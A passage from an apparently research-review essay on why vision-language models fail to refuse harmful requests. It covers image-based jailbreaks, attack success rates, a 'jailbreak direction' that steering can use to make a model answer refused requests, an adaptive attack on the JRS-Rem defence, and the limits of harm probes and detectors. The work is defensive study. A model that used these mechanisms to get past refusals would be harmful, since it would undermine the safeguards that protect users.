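Zou and colleagues then applied the text-trained probes to the prompts with images. The probes correctly classified about 95% of the safe prompts, but they also classified about 70% of the unsafe prompts as safe. Most of the errors were unsafe prompts classified as safe, so the images had not simply added random noise. Zou and colleagues call this effect "safety perception distortion".

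To measure it, they calculated a safety direction by subtracting the average hidden state for unsafe text from the average for safe text. They also calculated the shift caused by replacing captions with images. The more closely this shift matched the safety direction, the more often the attacks succeeded. Their defence, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, so unlike CMRM, it tries to preserve changes unrelated to safety. It needs a caption for every picture.

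A simpler explanation for the probe results is that the models did not understand the pictures well enough. A caption states what a picture shows, but a model given only the picture has to work it out. Zou and colleagues also showed the request to the VLM that wrote the captions, so the captions probably emphasised whatever mattered to the request. Wei and colleagues add that a picture can't easily convey abstract harms such as fraud. They also note that researchers usually have to reword a request when they move its harm into a picture, so the rewording may cause some of the failures.

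The 65% accuracy is surprisingly low compared with the results from *The First to Know*, where a probe on LLaVA's logits had an AUROC of 0.970 for harmful requests. In that experiment, however, the wording alone was enough to classify most of the requests. Zou and colleagues' 65% may be closer to what a probe can achieve when it must rely on the image.

### Jailbroken requests as a separate group

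Wei and colleagues instead used requests whose words are openly harmful even without the picture. They took 3,000 ordinary prompts from LLaVA's training data and 7,290 harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench and HADES, a benchmark that pairs 750 harmful requests with several kinds of picture. They divided the harmful prompts into those the model refused and those it answered, which they call jailbroken.

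Wei and colleagues found that jailbroken requests produced different hidden states from ordinary ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which suggests that the image does not hide the harm from the model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. At layer 19, the first direction separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and the second separated refused requests from jailbroken ones. In the middle and late layers, linear probes distinguished ordinary, refused and jailbroken requests almost perfectly. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B gave similar results.

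Wei and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. The separation between harmful and ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the models recognise harm, because the two sets of prompts come from different sources and differ in wording, subject and style of picture. A model could therefore represent them differently without representing harm. The same problem made the results of *The First to Know* hard to interpret.

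The separation between refused and jailbroken requests is more convincing because both groups come from the same benchmarks. Differences in subject matter might still explain some of the separation, since models refuse some kinds of request more often than others.

Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in many of the harmful answers. In one, LLaVA explained how to break into a device and then added that hacking is illegal, so it must have had some information about the harm. But the search for warnings also counted stock phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which often have nothing to do with safety. Even a real warning may be stylistic, or a response to the harmful answer the model has just written, as with the late refusals that Tang and colleagues observed.

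### The jailbreak direction

Wei and colleagues define the jailbreak direction at each layer as the difference between the average hidden states of jailbroken and refused requests, scaled to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

They then measure how far the image moves a prompt in this direction:

$$s = \big(h(\text{image, text}) - h(\text{text})\big) \cdot d$$

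Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole shift gives a value between −1 and 1 that measures how much of the shift points towards the jailbroken group. In the middle and late layers, this value was usually above 0.3 for jailbroken requests and below 0.1 for ordinary prompts.

The defence, JRS-Rem, removes this part of the shift when the value exceeds 0.2:

$$\hat{h} = h(\text{image, text}) - s\,d$$

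Suppose the average hidden state is (2, 6) for refused requests and (6, 3) for jailbroken ones. The difference is (4, −3), which gives a jailbreak direction of (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. Adding an image to a harmful request moves its hidden state from (3, 7) to (8, 7), a shift of (5, 0). The part of this shift along the jailbreak direction is 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the defence subtracts 4 × (0.8, −0.6) from the hidden state, leaving (4.8, 9.4). If a harmless image causes a shift of (3, 4), the part along the jailbreak direction is zero and the defence changes nothing.

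JRS-Rem needs 50 jailbroken and 50 refused requests to calculate the direction. It then has to process each prompt with and without its image, but it makes corrections only while the model computes the first token of the answer.

The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The pictures combine a generated image with harmful keywords, and the percentages are attack success rates.

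| Defence | HADES, harmful words | MM-SafetyBench, harmful words | HADES, harm only in picture | MM-SafetyBench, harm only in picture | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 32.1 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 52.6% | 30.1% | 15.3 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 60.4% | 38.3% | 30.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 35.3% | 19.1% | 31.6 |

ShiftDC did better on MM-SafetyBench than on HADES, perhaps partly because Wei and colleagues calculated its safety direction from MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests. JRS-Rem's direction came from HADES, but the method worked almost equally well on both benchmarks when the text was harmful. Calculating the direction from MM-SafetyBench or a third benchmark instead changed JRS-Rem's results by at most 1.7 percentage points.

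JRS-Rem also worked on other models. On HADES, it reduced the attack success rate from 71.7% to 2.1% for ShareGPT4V-7B and from 31.7% to 6.1% for InternVL-Chat-19B. Qwen3-VL-8B had much less room for improvement, with a rate of only 2.4% without a defence, which JRS-Rem reduced to 0.9%.

The defence made the models only slightly less useful. LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell by 0.5 and its ScienceQA accuracy did not change, while Qwen3-VL-8B's ScienceQA accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.3%. But these benchmarks contain ordinary questions, so they don't show whether the defence makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. A push towards refusal is most likely to do damage on those questions.

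Two interventions show that the jailbreak direction affects behaviour. Removing half of the shift along this direction reduced LLaVA's attack success rate on HADES to 46.2%, and removing the whole shift reduced it to 12.4%. A change of the same size as the full removal, made along a random direction, left the rate at 84.2%. Wei and colleagues also took harmful requests that LLaVA had refused and moved their hidden states along the jailbreak direction. LLaVA then answered 67.7% to 80.1% of them, depending on the size of the change, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

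These results are good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show that the model recognises harm. The direction comes from comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered, so it resembles the refusal direction in reverse. Steering a model towards refusal could make it refuse even if it hadn't recognised any harm, much as steering made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga.

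The JRS-Rem defence held up fairly well against an attacker who knew how it worked. An attack designed to avoid triggering it succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for an attack designed without the defence in mind. JRS-Rem corrects only what the image changes, so it can't stop text-only jailbreaks. It also requires access to the model's hidden states.

### Reading harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

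Choosing between the two explanations requires measuring recognition of harm separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues measured the two separately in three text-only models: Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

Removing the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's instruction lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. The rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The models received the whole harmful request with or without these tokens, so some of the decision to refuse seems to form there.

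Next, they calculated two average hidden states, one for harmful requests that a model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful group. The model's mistakes are the important cases, because their scores should differ in sign depending on whether the hidden state reflects harmfulness or refusal. A harmful request that the model answers should have a positive score if the hidden state reflects harmfulness and a negative score if it reflects refusal. The signs should be reversed for a harmless request that the model refuses.

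On average, harmful requests that the models answered had positive scores at the last token of the instruction and negative scores at the last input position. Harmless requests that the models refused showed the reverse. In Llama 2, the pattern at the last input position appeared only in the later layers.

These scores are only correlations. The causal evidence comes from the steering test that added a question about harm. In that test, mainly the harmfulness direction changed the models' judgement. The question was necessary because steering harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse.

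Some text jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact. Further training that made the models accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. So when these models fail to refuse a harmful request, they may still represent it internally as harmful.

Later work on text models partly supports the distinction. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families and finds that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that the two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.16) in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. But refusal seemed to depend specifically on harm in only two of the four models it compared. In a third, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

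Nobody seems to have published a version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment that uses images. This is a serious gap because Liu, Zou and Wei and their colleagues all relied on hidden states at the last input position. If VLMs work like the text models, a harmful request that the model is about to answer will look safe at that position even if the model has recognised the harm. Zou and colleagues' text-trained probes would then misclassify the request, as they did in their experiments.

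This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that jailbroken requests differ from ordinary ones at the same position. A hidden state can be closer to the harmless average than to the refused average and still be easy to distinguish from both, especially when the harmless examples come from a different dataset.

A direct test would measure the harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction. In LLaVA, the image comes before the text, so the signal there can reflect both. A researcher could give the model the same openly harmful request with no image, a blank image and a related picture. If the signal stayed the same while refusals fell, the model would be recognising the harm but failing to refuse. To test harm that appears only in the picture, the researcher could keep the question the same and replace a harmless picture with a harmful one. If the signal barely changed, the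 model would be failing to recognise the harm.

### Giving some parts of the image less weight

Researchers can also change the image's influence instead of correcting the hidden state afterwards. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, multiply each visual token by a weight between 0 and 1. Their method chooses the weights separately for each prompt by minimising this loss:

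$$L(\alpha) = f(\alpha) \cdot v + \lambda\,\lVert f(\alpha) - f(1) \rVert$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of weights on the visual tokens, and $f(\alpha)$ is the hidden state at the last input position with those weights. The unit vector $v$ points from harmful text requests to harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues calculate it from 32 examples of each.

The first term shrinks as the hidden state moves towards the harmful text requests. The second penalises moving the state far from its original position $f(1)$, where every token has full weight. The method takes four optimisation steps, then removes visual tokens with very low weights before the model answers. It doesn't need a caption or a text-only copy of the prompt.

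The idea is that an attack hides a harmful request's resemblance to other harmful requests, and changing the weights can restore it. An ordinary prompt has no such resemblance to restore. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 HADES prompts and 100 MM-Vet questions, and the HADES prompts moved much further than the MM-Vet questions. The two sets also differ in wording, which may explain part of the result.

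A LLaVA model built on Llama 2 refused more of VLGuard's harmful instructions. The share it failed to refuse fell from 66.5% to 7.4% when the pictures were harmless, and from 77.6% to 25.5% when the pictures were harmful too.

The improvement in safety was much smaller than these figures suggest, because they count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. GPT-4o judged only 4.7% of the answers about harmless pictures to be harmful before the defence, and 3.1% afterwards. For harmful pictures, the share fell from 11.8% to 6.8%. The defence therefore mostly turned answers that were already harmless into refusals.

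Giving each token a separate weight helps preserve visual information. When Jiang and colleagues gave every visual token a weight of 0.1, LLaVA described a man and a dog in a burning building as a man with a torch in front of a warehouse. With separate weights, it described the man, the dog and the fire correctly. It also mistakenly mentioned a fire extinguisher, an error that Jiang and colleagues had counted as an invented detail when it appeared with every weight set to 0.5.

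The result for harmless pictures fits the second explanation, since the method restored refusals without giving the model any new information about harm. This evidence is not conclusive, because the method moves the model's hidden state towards the hidden states produced by harmful text requests. That could trigger a refusal even if the model had not recognised the harm in the original prompt.

### When the danger is in the scene

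In some prompts, neither the question nor any single object in the picture is obviously harmful. For *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 75 pictures of situations before, during or after an activity. Each picture has a question that asks the model to interpret the situation, and a useful answer would help someone pursue a harmful aim that the question never mentions. They also made four versions of each picture in other visual styles, for a total of 375 prompts.

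Eight VLMs gave harmful help on an average of 59.4% of the prompts, ranging from 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B to 72.3% for GLM-4.1V-9B. GPT-5.6 Luna gave harmful help on 54.1% of them. In one example, it refused an explicit request both as text and with a related picture, but answered a question about a scene.

For these rates, an attack counted as successful if GPT-4o-mini scored the answer at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and at least 3 out of 5 for both detail and relevance to the harmful aim. The bar for harmfulness is fairly low, so some of the successful answers may be only mildly dangerous.

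To look for an internal signal, Wu and colleagues applied HiddenDetect's list of refusal and risk words to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B. They compared the scenes with openly harmful text and five kinds of image attack. Across the layers, the scenes' scores most resembled those of MM-SafetyBench's pictures. In the last third of the layers, the scenes scored about 0.002 lower in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Refusal words and risk words both scored lower, as one would expect if the models were less likely to recognise the harm. In LLaVA, the difference was not statistically significant.

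This is only weak support for the first explanation. A cosine difference of 0.002 is small, and what it means for the model's behaviour is unclear. The comparison also had no harmless scenes, so the scores don't show whether the models responded differently to dangerous scenes than to ordinary ones.

The signal also depended on what the model had written. While Qwen3-VL answered freely, its score was 0.0033 lower for scenes than for optimised image noise. When Wu and colleagues made it begin both answers with the same eight tokens, the difference almost disappeared. Measurements taken during an answer may therefore reflect the answer as much as the prompt.

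### Which explanation fits which requests

When a blank image makes a model answer an openly harmful request, the second explanation is more plausible. The image contains nothing that could hide or change the meaning of the words, and the model understands them well enough to give a relevant answer. The image could still weaken the model's recognition of the request as harmful, since a model can understand a request without classifying it as harmful.

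A related picture can weaken refusal further. When Wei and colleagues added different amounts of noise to HADES pictures, LLaVA answered more of the harmful requests as the pictures became clearer, and it also answered more when the picture matched the request more closely. This suggests that failure to recognize harm isn't the main problem, since clearer evidence of harm should otherwise have made the model refuse more often.

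One possible reason is that a matching picture makes the model treat the request as an ordinary question about an image. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which refused 90.7% of openly harmful requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half of the cases where the harmful image changed a refusal into an answer, the model referred to the image before complying. The delayed refusal signal in LLaVA is also consistent with the model detecting the harm too late to refuse. But adding an image, even a blank one, made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often, from 85.6% of these requests to between 88% and 99%.

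The first explanation fits better when only the picture conveys the harm. Li and colleagues found refusal rates of 10% to 93% for harmful pictures with a neutral question, and 61% to 100% when the images showed harmful text instead. The vision encoder processed the harmful content in both cases, so the presence of an image can't explain the difference. The models seem to recognise harm more reliably in written text than in pictures.

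With Wei and colleagues' defence, attacks on LLaVA also succeeded more often when the harm was only in the picture (35.3% on HADES) than when the words were harmful (12.4%). This would be expected if removing an obstacle to refusal helps only when the model has recognised something to refuse. In InternVL-Chat-19B, however, the defence reduced the success rate of the same picture-only attacks from 67.7% to 3.6%. Perhaps that model recognised the harm more reliably than LLaVA did, particularly as the pictures contained harmful keywords.

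For newer models, failing to recognise harm may now be the larger problem. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B complied with only 2.4% of the openly harmful HADES requests, but it gave harmful help with 45.6% of Wu and colleagues' scenes. The two groups judged harm differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Defences that restore the backbone's existing refusals can do little about such scenes if the model never recognises the harm.

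## Whether probes detect harm or only wording

Much of the evidence about what VLMs recognise comes from probes, which are informative only if they detect harm itself rather than phrases that tend to accompany it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for harmful requests mostly detect wording. They tested text prompts only, on Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, so their results apply to VLMs only indirectly, through the language models that VLMs are built on. They show convincingly that their own probes relied on wording, but not that the hidden states lack information about harm. Probes trained on better-matched prompts perform well where theirs failed.

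### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both groups. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. On other prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

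They then tested the probes on new datasets, using harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The harmless training prompts had come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows how many prompts from each new dataset the probes flagged as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training set | Correct on familiar data | Dolly (harmless) flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
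|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

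A badly placed threshold can cause a drop like this even when a probe still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones. But moving the threshold is unlikely to fix the probe in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set that Wang and colleagues tried, because in those the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

Grammar may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would miss AdvBench's commands and flag some of Dolly's questions, which is roughly what happened.

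Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results from different layers fit it. Probes on the first layer were right about 94% to 98% of the time on familiar data, although the last token's hidden state contains very little information about the rest of the prompt at that layer. Those probes may have needed only something as simple as the final punctuation mark. On AdvBench, the first-layer probes were right 23% to 33% of the time, and those on the middle and last layers 32% to 46%. Using later layers therefore helped a little but didn't solve the problem.

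Safety training made no clear difference either. In Wang and colleagues' figures for unfamiliar data, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma did marginally better than the base version (34.2% against 33.1%), but the base versions of Llama and Qwen did slightly better than the tuned ones. They nevertheless write that instruction-tuned models did marginally better than base models.

### Counting words

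Next, Wang and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which sees only how often each word or short phrase occurs in a prompt. Its score is

$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times that word $w$ occurs. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and a prompt contains one word that is 20 times as common in harmful prompts and another that is four times as common in harmless ones. The odds that the prompt is harmful are then 20 to 4, or a probability of 0.83. The order of the words makes no difference.

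This classifier was right 84% to 100% of the time on familiar data, and usually more than 95%. These datasets are therefore too easy to show whether a probe detects anything more than vocabulary. The probes didn't necessarily use the same clues as the classifier, though, and the same caveat applies to the CLIP classifier in *The First to Know*.

Researchers still draw strong conclusions from tests of this kind. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores (which penalize both missed cases and false alarms) of 83% to 99% for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that information about safety is linearly separable in the hidden states. But those probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of the model's hidden states needs only about 4,100. Their scores therefore can't show that a linear boundary would be enough, or that the boundary has much to do with harm.

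### Harmless requests in harmful form

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar, without changing the grammar or the number of words. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

These cleaned prompts are harmless, so low accuracy means that a probe still flags them as harmful. The paper is confusing on this point. It predicts that a probe that really detects harm would do much worse on the cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if the prompts still count as malicious. But it later treats the errors as false alarms, and only that reading fits the results of the next step.

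In that step, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, changing their sentence structure but keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and the original harmful prompts.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
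| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Llama probe flagged 79.4% of AdvBench's cleaned prompts but only 4.0% after rephrasing, though they were harmless both times, so phrasing must have had a large effect on its decisions. Some of the cleaned prompts may have been strange or still slightly suspicious, because GPT-4o could leave in a phrase about secrecy or produce nonsense (its instructions suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes"). That could explain some of the false alarms, but probably not a difference of 75 percentage points.

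Wang and colleagues rephrased the harmless versions but not the harmful originals, which would have been a useful comparison. If the probe had classified the rephrased harmful prompts as harmless too, it would have been relying almost entirely on phrasing. If it had still flagged them, it would have been using content as well.

Individual words also affected the probes, which gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions. Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on single words in fine-tuned VLMs.

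Changing the type of classifier didn't help. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99.0% on familiar data and only about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". That goes too far, because all three classifiers learned from the same data and could have used the same shortcut.

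### What a failed probe shows

Training a probe favors any boundary that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If every harmful example also differs from every harmless one in wording, training does not favor harm over wording, and the probe will rely most on whichever difference is larger in the hidden states.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for phrasing and the second for harm. Harmful training prompts are at (4, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A probe whose boundary is as far as possible from both points gives a prompt at $(x, y)$ the score $4x + y$ and flags it if the score exceeds 8.5. A cleaned prompt, which keeps the phrasing without the harm, is at (4, 0) and scores 16, so the probe flags it. A harmful request in ordinary phrasing is at (0, 1) and scores 1, so the probe misses it. Wang and colleagues found these same errors, which occur here even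 though the second number alone identifies every harmful prompt.

Wang and colleagues' own data also suggests that the models have information about harm. When asked directly whether each prompt was malicious, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The logits for "Yes" and "No" are linear functions of the final hidden state, so a linear probe on that state could have done just as well. Wang and colleagues accept that the models understand harmfulness but argue that the probes fail to use that understanding.

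This doesn't settle what the model represents when it isn't asked. The question may lead the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't, and the original probes used prompts without it. Wang and colleagues also don't report how the models judged the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the models' answers might depend partly on wording too.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether asking a model to classify its input makes a probe more reliable. They added a short instruction after the user's message, read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and tested each probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to label the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points on average. Asking it to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, raised AUROC by 3.6 points. So the gain can't depend on asking about harm, and David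 and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harm itself.

More varied training data made a larger difference. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench without being trained on it, whereas Wang and colleagues' probe on the same model caught 41.7%. The model's hidden states must have contained a usable signal that the probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset didn't detect.

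The signal was still unreliable. Fomin's probe detected only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the final formatting token. Across all the datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary tests to 0.912 on datasets it had not been trained on.

Fomin also trained a classifier on the same hidden states to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Removing the directions that identified datasets made the harm probe 1.75 percentage points worse on new datasets, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Some directions therefore seem to carry information about both the dataset and harm, so researchers can't simply remove the dataset information. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, also failed to close the gap.

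To show that information about harm is absent, a researcher would need training data in which wording doesn't predict harm, and enough of it for a probe to learn the difference. Both linear and nonlinear probes would have to stay near chance at every layer and relevant token position. The same procedure should also find an equally subtle property that the model is known to represent. Even then, the result would show only that these probes couldn't find the information.

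If a model refuses one request and answers another that differs only in whether it is harmful, its hidden states must differ in some way that affects the answer. Steering gives stronger evidence about what such a difference represents. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along a harmfulness direction changed a model's judgement of harm, which would be unlikely if the direction represented only phrasing.

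### Training on matched pairs

In the toy example, the fix is to add harmless prompts with harmful-sounding phrasing, at (4, 0), and harmful prompts with ordinary phrasing, at (0, 1). Phrasing then no longer predicts the label. The boundary furthest from all four groups uses only the second number and flags a prompt if that number exceeds 0.5.

XSTest has pairs close to this, since it includes both safe and harmful questions with the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained probes on seven of the eight groups of these pairs and tested them on the remaining group, repeating this for each group. Probes on four base models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.728.

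He then applied the base models' probes to their instruction-tuned versions without retraining. The AUROC was about 0.93 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, two of the models Wang and colleagues had studied. This is the best evidence that the false alarms on XSTest came from the training data rather than from a lack of information in the hidden states.

The probe's advantage over the text classifier may exaggerate how well it detects harm. Distinguishing a person from a process in an unfamiliar question requires general information about words, which a language model contains and a letter-counting classifier doesn't. A classifier trained on the output of a separate text encoder would have been a fairer comparison.

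Matched training also didn't solve the problem for prompts from another source. On OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, the same probes scored only 0.669 to 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes wrongly flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms were mainly on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

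Two studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, help explain the value and limits of matching. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) identifies position and formatting as shortcuts in the usual training data. Its remedy adds harmless examples that match the attacks in position and formatting, along with attacks written as plain text, so that formatting doesn't predict the label. It also keeps ordinary traffic in the training data, since a probe trained only on difficult contrasts might behave unpredictably on everyday requests.

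Researchers can remove only the shortcuts they think of. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes adding 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of two text classifiers. The false alarms disappeared on similar prompts that the researchers had prepared but remained on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 didn't solve this. These were fine-tuned classifiers, not probes, but Tsatsos found the same problem on OR-Bench. Both the matched examples and the test examples need to come from several sources.

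### Matched pairs with images

Nobody seems to have repeated the cleaned-data test with images. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They tested whether the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B contain information about a harm that depends on both the picture and the request.

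An initial check of five existing benchmarks found a shortcut in each. In MMSafeAware, a classifier using only simple colour statistics perfectly separated the safe pictures from the unsafe ones. VSCBench and MSSBench had no such obvious colour difference, but probes that read only the visual tokens still reached AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899 on new pictures. Those tokens come before the question, so they can't contain information about it.

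Using the same picture for a harmless and a harmful request prevents a probe from telling them apart by the picture alone. Zhang and colleagues made 198 such pairs from MOSSBench. A probe on Qwen3-VL reached 0.939 with the pictures, and a probe that received a plain grey canvas in place of every picture reached 0.965, so the pictures weren't needed. The grey-canvas probe still reached 0.976 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 words associated with danger. It could still have been recognising harm in the text rather than superficial wording, because the requests themselves differed in harmfulness.

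They then built groups of four prompts by combining a safe and a hazardous picture with a request to act and a request to describe. Only the request to act paired with the hazardous picture was unsafe, so neither the picture nor the text alone was enough to identify the unsafe prompt. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the picture shows fresh food and harmful if it shows spoiled food, but asking for a description is harmless with either picture.

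The measure was how often a probe gave the unsafe combination the highest score in its group. A text-only probe can't exceed 50%, because it gives the request to act the same score with both pictures. The same limit applies to an image-only probe, which gives each picture the same score with both requests. In 600 groups made from MSSBench, probes that read the final prompt token at an early-to-middle layer were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen3-VL and 93.0% for SmolVLM2.

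These hidden states must therefore contain information about both the picture and the request, which many earlier experiments with VLMs couldn't establish. But the model may not have combined the two into a judgement about harm. Suppose a hazardous picture adds 1 to a probe's score and a request to act adds 1. The unsafe combination scores 2 and the other three score 1, 1 and 0, so the probe can rank the unsafe one first by addition alone.

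Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the picture and the text through the model separately and then joining the two hidden states. Probes on the joined states were right 93.0% and 85.9% of the time. Letting the model combine the picture and text itself added only 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points.

A probe could also use a separate shortcut to detect each of the two parts. All the requests to describe came from eight templates, so a probe could recognise them by their wording. The hazardous pictures could share some visual feature unrelated to the hazard. The design prevents a probe from succeeding with one shortcut, but not with one in the text and another in the pictures. Testing the probe on new templates and pictures from another source would help show whether it relies on these shortcuts.

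Accuracy fell in the last layer, to 83.1% for Qwen3-VL and 55.6% for SmolVLM2, below the results for the joined states. Probes that read only the last layer, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, could therefore miss information that was easier to read in earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues didn't record the models' answers, so it is unknown whether the models used this information to decide when to refuse.

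Transfer between benchmarks was poor. Probes trained on VSCBench and tested on MSSBench, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained and tested on the same benchmark. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the transferred probes caught 6% to 14% of the unsafe examples on average, and using the test labels to choose the best threshold hardly helped. These probes read only the visual tokens, so their failure shows that the image cues in one benchmark don't carry over to the other. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same transfer test on the probes that succeeded on the groups of four.

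## Detecting kinds of attack the detector was not trained on

A deployed detector receives requests unlike anything in its training data. Some are new kinds of attack, but most are harmless. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tests detectors on both. The paper's method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), measures whether a request's hidden state is closer to harmless or to harmful examples. On data from sources absent from its training data, RCS reached an AUROC of 0.986, but it flagged 10% to 25% of harmless inputs. If harmful requests are rare, nearly all of such a detector's flags are false alarms.

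### Unfamiliar but harmless images

JailDAM, the detector by Nian and colleagues, learns only from harmless inputs, so it doesn't depend on examples of known attacks. The version that the RCS researchers tested uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained on CLIP's embeddings of harmless questions from MM-Vet. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so JailDAM treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack.

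When the test contained only MM-Vet questions and attacks from MM-SafetyBench, JailDAM caught 97.6% of the attacks, and 94.9% of the inputs it flagged were attacks (its precision). The researchers then added to the test two kinds of harmless input that were missing from the training data, questions about medical images and text-only instructions. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of the attacks, but its precision fell to 56.9%.

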